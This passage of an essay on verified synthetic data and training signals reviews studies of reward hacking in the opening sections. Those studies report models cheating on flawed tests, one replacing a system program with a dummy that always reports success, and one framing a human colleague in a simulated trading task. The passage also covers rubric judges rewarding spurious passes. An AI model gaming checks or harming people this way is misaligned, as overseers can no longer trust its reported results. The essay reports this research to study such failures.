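Later attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, used four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat in most settings. In the worst of these runs, misconduct averaged 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests. When the models learned about the tricks from documents, only the two Olmo models began to cheat, and their misconduct averaged 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a test in which a model working as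 a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65% of the time. Training on the documents had already made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating. It eventually cheated on nearly every attempt, and it became more misaligned on other evaluations. When trained with an inoculation prompt, it scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts, so whether the prompts work may depend on the model.

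They also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this, defending the idea in debate and approving of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The team suspects that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. Other documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical views, influenced the model as intended. Synthetic text may therefore be better at creating an association than at replacing one, and a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to which has happened.

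In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating barely spread to broader misconduct. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable tests. Both learned to cheat, sometimes inventively. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but their misconduct on the tests from the Anthropic study stayed close to zero or no higher than before training. Neither model had read documents about the tricks, and the varied tasks may have taught them specific techniques rather than a general tendency to misbehave. Earlier safety training could also have protected them. Cheating in training has led to broad misconduct in some models, then, but it doesn't always.

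Preventing the cheating remains the most direct remedy, and developers put considerable work into it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites the Anthropic finding and lists 305 repairs its team made across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. In one public set of programming tasks, the correct solution was still in the project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes combining alignment documents in mid-training with a separate agent that searched the tasks for exploits. The team repaired the tasks and repeated the search until the agent found no more exploits.

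### Correctness, content and the training signal

Of the possible reasons a model trained this way might be safer, the truth of its training text has the least support. Three studies made models safer without needing to remove false statements. Chen and colleagues selected text by subject, Maini and colleagues selected it by harm, and Tice and colleagues got their largest improvement from fiction.

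Selecting what text a model trains on can limit what it knows, especially where the missing facts are hard to work out, and can shape its behaviour when later training is light. When models go through extensive reinforcement learning, the training signal seems to have more influence than the selected text. OpenAI's reasoning training removed most of the difference between models trained on good and bad documents, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment, 24 steps of rewarded cheating overrode the effect of 200 million tokens of text meant to make the cheating harmless. However, the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the inoculation results, the same cheating earned the same reward with and without the inoculation prompt, but only models trained without the prompt became broadly misaligned.

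Correctness still matters for safety, mainly the correctness of the verifier. An accurate verifier doesn't reward cheating, but it would reward a successful attack on a server.

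## What cannot be checked, and who decides what counts as correct?

Most of the verifiers described so far check work that has a definite right answer. Many requests have no such answer, such as those for advice on changing jobs or for a wedding poem. To verify responses to these requests, developers need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want.

### How far a verifier reaches

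Every subject has its proxies, and each can miss something that matters:

| Subject | Proxy | What the proxy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Lean accepts the proof | Two conditions in the statement contradict each other, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing |
| Code with tests | The program passes | A payroll program pays everyone correctly but leaves their bank details open to anyone |
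| Empirical facts | A source supports the statement | The source gives a town's population from before its factory closed |
| Forecasts | What happened | It rains after a forecast of a 5% chance, which doesn't show that 5% was wrong |
| Advice | A checklist | The answer covers every item about a medicine and adds a false claim about side effects |
| Taste | Readers' votes | Voters choose the poem that is easiest to like at first reading |
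| Ethics | Majority opinion | Majorities have accepted slavery |

In mathematics, code and most factual matters, people who notice such a gap can usually agree on how to close it. Forecasts also have a clear standard, but the outcomes arrive late, and it takes many of them to judge a forecaster. With advice, experts agree on some points but not others. With taste and ethics, people disagree about the standard itself, so a more accurate measurement wouldn't settle the disagreement.

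Even the small step from mathematics to code affects training. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several solutions, and reinforcement learning consistently helped more in mathematics than in programming. The paper attributes this partly to unit tests, which are a noisier check than comparing mathematical answers.

### Rubrics and model judges

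Developers have tried to use rubrics to extend verification to open-ended work. A rubric is a list of criteria for the reply to one request. If the request is about chest pain, for example, one criterion might be that the reply should name the signs of an emergency. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a reply meets the first two, it earns 0.8.

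Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this with having a judge give each reply a single overall score. Their best version did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and 7% better on a set of difficult science questions. The team works at Scale AI, which sells training data.

A later study from the same company, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), found serious weaknesses. It used three leading models from different developers as a reference panel. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 against human graders in medicine and science on macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tasks, so the best model judges are roughly as good as another expert,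 though experts often disagree.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected.

| | Cheap judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
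| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New passes that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New passes that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

When a model was trained in medicine with a judge that agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, most of its gain was spurious by the end. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The judges made mundane mistakes, accepting half of a two-part requirement, crediting a claim that the reply only implied, or accepting a statement that was merely on the same topic.

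A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges with the rubric rated the trained model's replies higher, while judges giving an overall verdict without it rated the original model's higher. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' data had positive weights, so adding a false sentence didn't lower the score unless a criterion covered it. The judges without a rubric were models too, so their ratings don't prove that the replies got worse, but the loss of accuracy is worrying in medicine.

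### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

The lack of verifiers in some subjects would matter less if training on checkable subjects also improved performance in the others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model in separate runs. Each run used 5,000 prompts, and only the prompts and the reward changed between runs. In some runs, the reward was based on whether the final answer was correct. In others, it came from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored each reply without seeing a reference answer.

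| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Half of each, with answer check and reward model | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. The gap remained even for a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, which scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training on conversation did nearly as well on MATH-500 as training with the answer check, although training with the answer check did slightly better on harder competition problems.

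AlpacaEval's judge is a model, which may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model. Longer replies don't explain the difference, though, since a similar gap remained on another conversation benchmark after a correction for length and formatting. The main runs also didn't include random rewards, which alone can improve Qwen models' performance on mathematics. So the near-tie on MATH-500 may be due more to Qwen than to the reward models.

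Combining the two kinds of reward may be most practical. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards beat either alone. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the mixture had the best MATH-500 score but was well behind on conversation, perhaps because it contained half as many conversation prompts.

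Other evidence on transfer is mixed:

- *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites work in which reinforcement learning on mathematics helped in many other fields, while imitating mathematical solutions helped much less.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at programming, the opposite of the HumanEval result above.
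- In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 coding tasks raised scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On one made up of projects that take hours, the model went from completing 1 of 20 to completing 5.

The last result is impressive, but it shows transfer from one kind of checkable computer work to another, so it provides little evidence about advice or ethics.

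### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, thinks generating data is the wrong approach altogether. In August 2026, on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or data-generating program, so generated data can describe only a small, inaccurate world. Such data won't include the wear in a particular robot's motors or what other people are thinking.

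Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. He argued that before training a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly. The interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and keep correcting them against the real world. He does not object to simulators that an agent builds and corrects from its own experience. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop agents that learn this way, so they have a stake in the argument.

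The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* points out that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. The balloon problem's three sentences contain everything needed to solve it, so facts about a real park wouldn't change the answer.

Sutton's own work also contains the reply that experience is itself a verifier. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can build up and keep only as much knowledge as it can check for itself. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, he and David Silver date the start of the "Era of Experience" to AlphaProof, which learned by interacting with a formal proof system. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton also credits Claude Code with true discovery,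 because something tests its output.

But AlphaProof trained on its own proofs, which Lean had checked, so it is also an example of verified synthetic data. Sutton's objection is therefore much stronger against generated text that nothing outside the generator has tested, and against simulators that nobody corrects. He and the supporters of verified data largely agree on the value of verification.

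Experience works best as a verifier when results are quick and clear, as they are in a computer terminal, where every command produces one. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark. Career advice is much harder to learn from, because the result may take ten years and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

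Somebody also has to choose which experiences count as success. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, raises this problem and asks what should happen when two signals conflict. For example, a patient may be pleased with a doctor's advice today but sicker because of it next year. Observing both outcomes doesn't determine how much weight each should have.

### Who decides when facts are disputed?

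On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk posted a plan for the Grok models, which his company xAI develops, and complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*). He said Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge with Grok*). xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

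The complaint has some merit, since raw web text contains errors. Few people would object to correcting a wrong date of birth, but Musk also had contested subjects in mind. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) reports that he asked users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true. Four months earlier, according to The Decoder, an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised.

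In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. It opened with more than 885,000 articles, according to Espinosa Wang's *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* (2026). Grok had worked through a million popular Wikipedia entries, changing them and adding material from the web. Readers can suggest corrections, but xAI has not published its rules for reviewing them. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reports that updates stopped in April 2026. They have since resumed, according to Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, a Russian news report. So xAI has done some of the rewriting, but Grokipedia's existence doesn't show that the company has retrained Grok on the articles.

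A model's fact-checking can miss errors even when the facts are not in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* reports that Grok wrote an article of about 10,000 words on the video creator Nuseir Yassin, who judged it 95% accurate. But Grok's article said that he had married and divorced, when he had never been married. Yassin could correct this from personal knowledge that Grok did not have.

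On disputed subjects, the choice of verifier can decide the answer. According to *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, five leading models often gave different verdicts on the same statement. The test probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the models could not abstain. One reader discussing the study online cited the claim that people who prefer less cheerful music tend to be more intelligent. One model answered that research supports this with important caveats, which are lost when a model must choose between labels such as "true" and "misleading". A developer who filters a corpus with one of these models adopts its verdicts, and repeated training then draws the new model towards them.

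A single editor could also make errors harder for a model to detect. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that training a model to predict text gives it no built-in preference for truth. Models favour true statements when false ones are harder to compress, usually because the errors are inconsistent. Errors on the web often contradict one another, but if one model rewrote everything, its mistakes might all follow the same pattern, which a new model could learn as easily as the truth.

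### Recording who said what

Scientist AI, a design from the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit LawZero, would label disputed claims instead of correcting them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to write only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements into the training data as facts. Most other text would enter as a record that a certain source made a certain claim.

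The balloon thread would therefore become "a forum user wrote that Jake brought 9 balloons", which is true. "Jake brought 9 balloons" would be a separate statement whose truth was not observed. The model, called the Predictor, would learn to estimate the probability of such statements from all the evidence, including how well they explain what people wrote. A user could then ask the Predictor what is true as well as what people tend to say.

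The design offers less for ethics. Everyone can agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about the status of moral claims. But Bengio and colleagues say that if moral truths exist, the Predictor is not guaranteed to find them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the Predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a given moral principle without caring about the principle. People would still have to choose the principle.

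Somebody also has to sort the data into facts and claims. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but under the paper's rules a scientific theory that someone has communicated counts as a claim. The two are compatible, because the format for facts can also express a hypothesis that the Predictor has to assess. Still, the example shows that sorting takes judgement, and the paper sets out requirements for it without a finished algorithm. The paper also assumes that nobody has deliberately skewed the choice of observations, which people would contest in a political dispute.

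Scientist AI also conflicts with Sutton's programme, in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers, because they think such signals train a model to influence the world instead of describing it. Their design remains a proposal, but BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries' governments are contributing 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero's work.

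### What web text records

Scientist AI also suggests a reason to keep false web text. Even a false post is good evidence of what somebody wrote. Sutton said that no synthetic data could reveal what is in other people's minds. People's writing is one of the few large records of what they think.

This matters most for people who are poorly represented in training data. Wikipedia has articles in more than 300 languages, according to Espinosa Wang, while Grokipedia's first articles were all in English. SYNTH drew on fewer than 60,000 Wikipedia articles. In a language with few speakers online, a generator is likely to write awkwardly, and a judge model may reject a correct local expression because it was rare in the model's training data. Developers can generate more text about a neglected group, but Momha (2026), in *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data in the Era of Agentic AI*, warns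 that this can introduce new biases or hide existing ones. The added text reflects the generator's assumptions about the group, so the data may look balanced but no longer show real patterns of discrimination.

Summarizing can also easily remove disagreement. An accurate summary of 50 reviews of a clinic may include that most patients were satisfied but leave out why three never went back. Accounts of ordinary life, such as caring for a parent with dementia, contain little that a program could mark right or wrong, yet good advice depends on knowing what these accounts describe.

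These are arguments, not experimental results. To test them, researchers could train matched models with and without such text and have native speakers, or people with the relevant experience, judge the replies. The web also over-represents people who post a lot, and some of its text is now machine-generated.

Even the balloon thread is useful for training a model. A tutor needs to recognise the mistake behind a child's answer of 9 to explain it, and a corpus of only correct solutions would contain no examples of that mistake.
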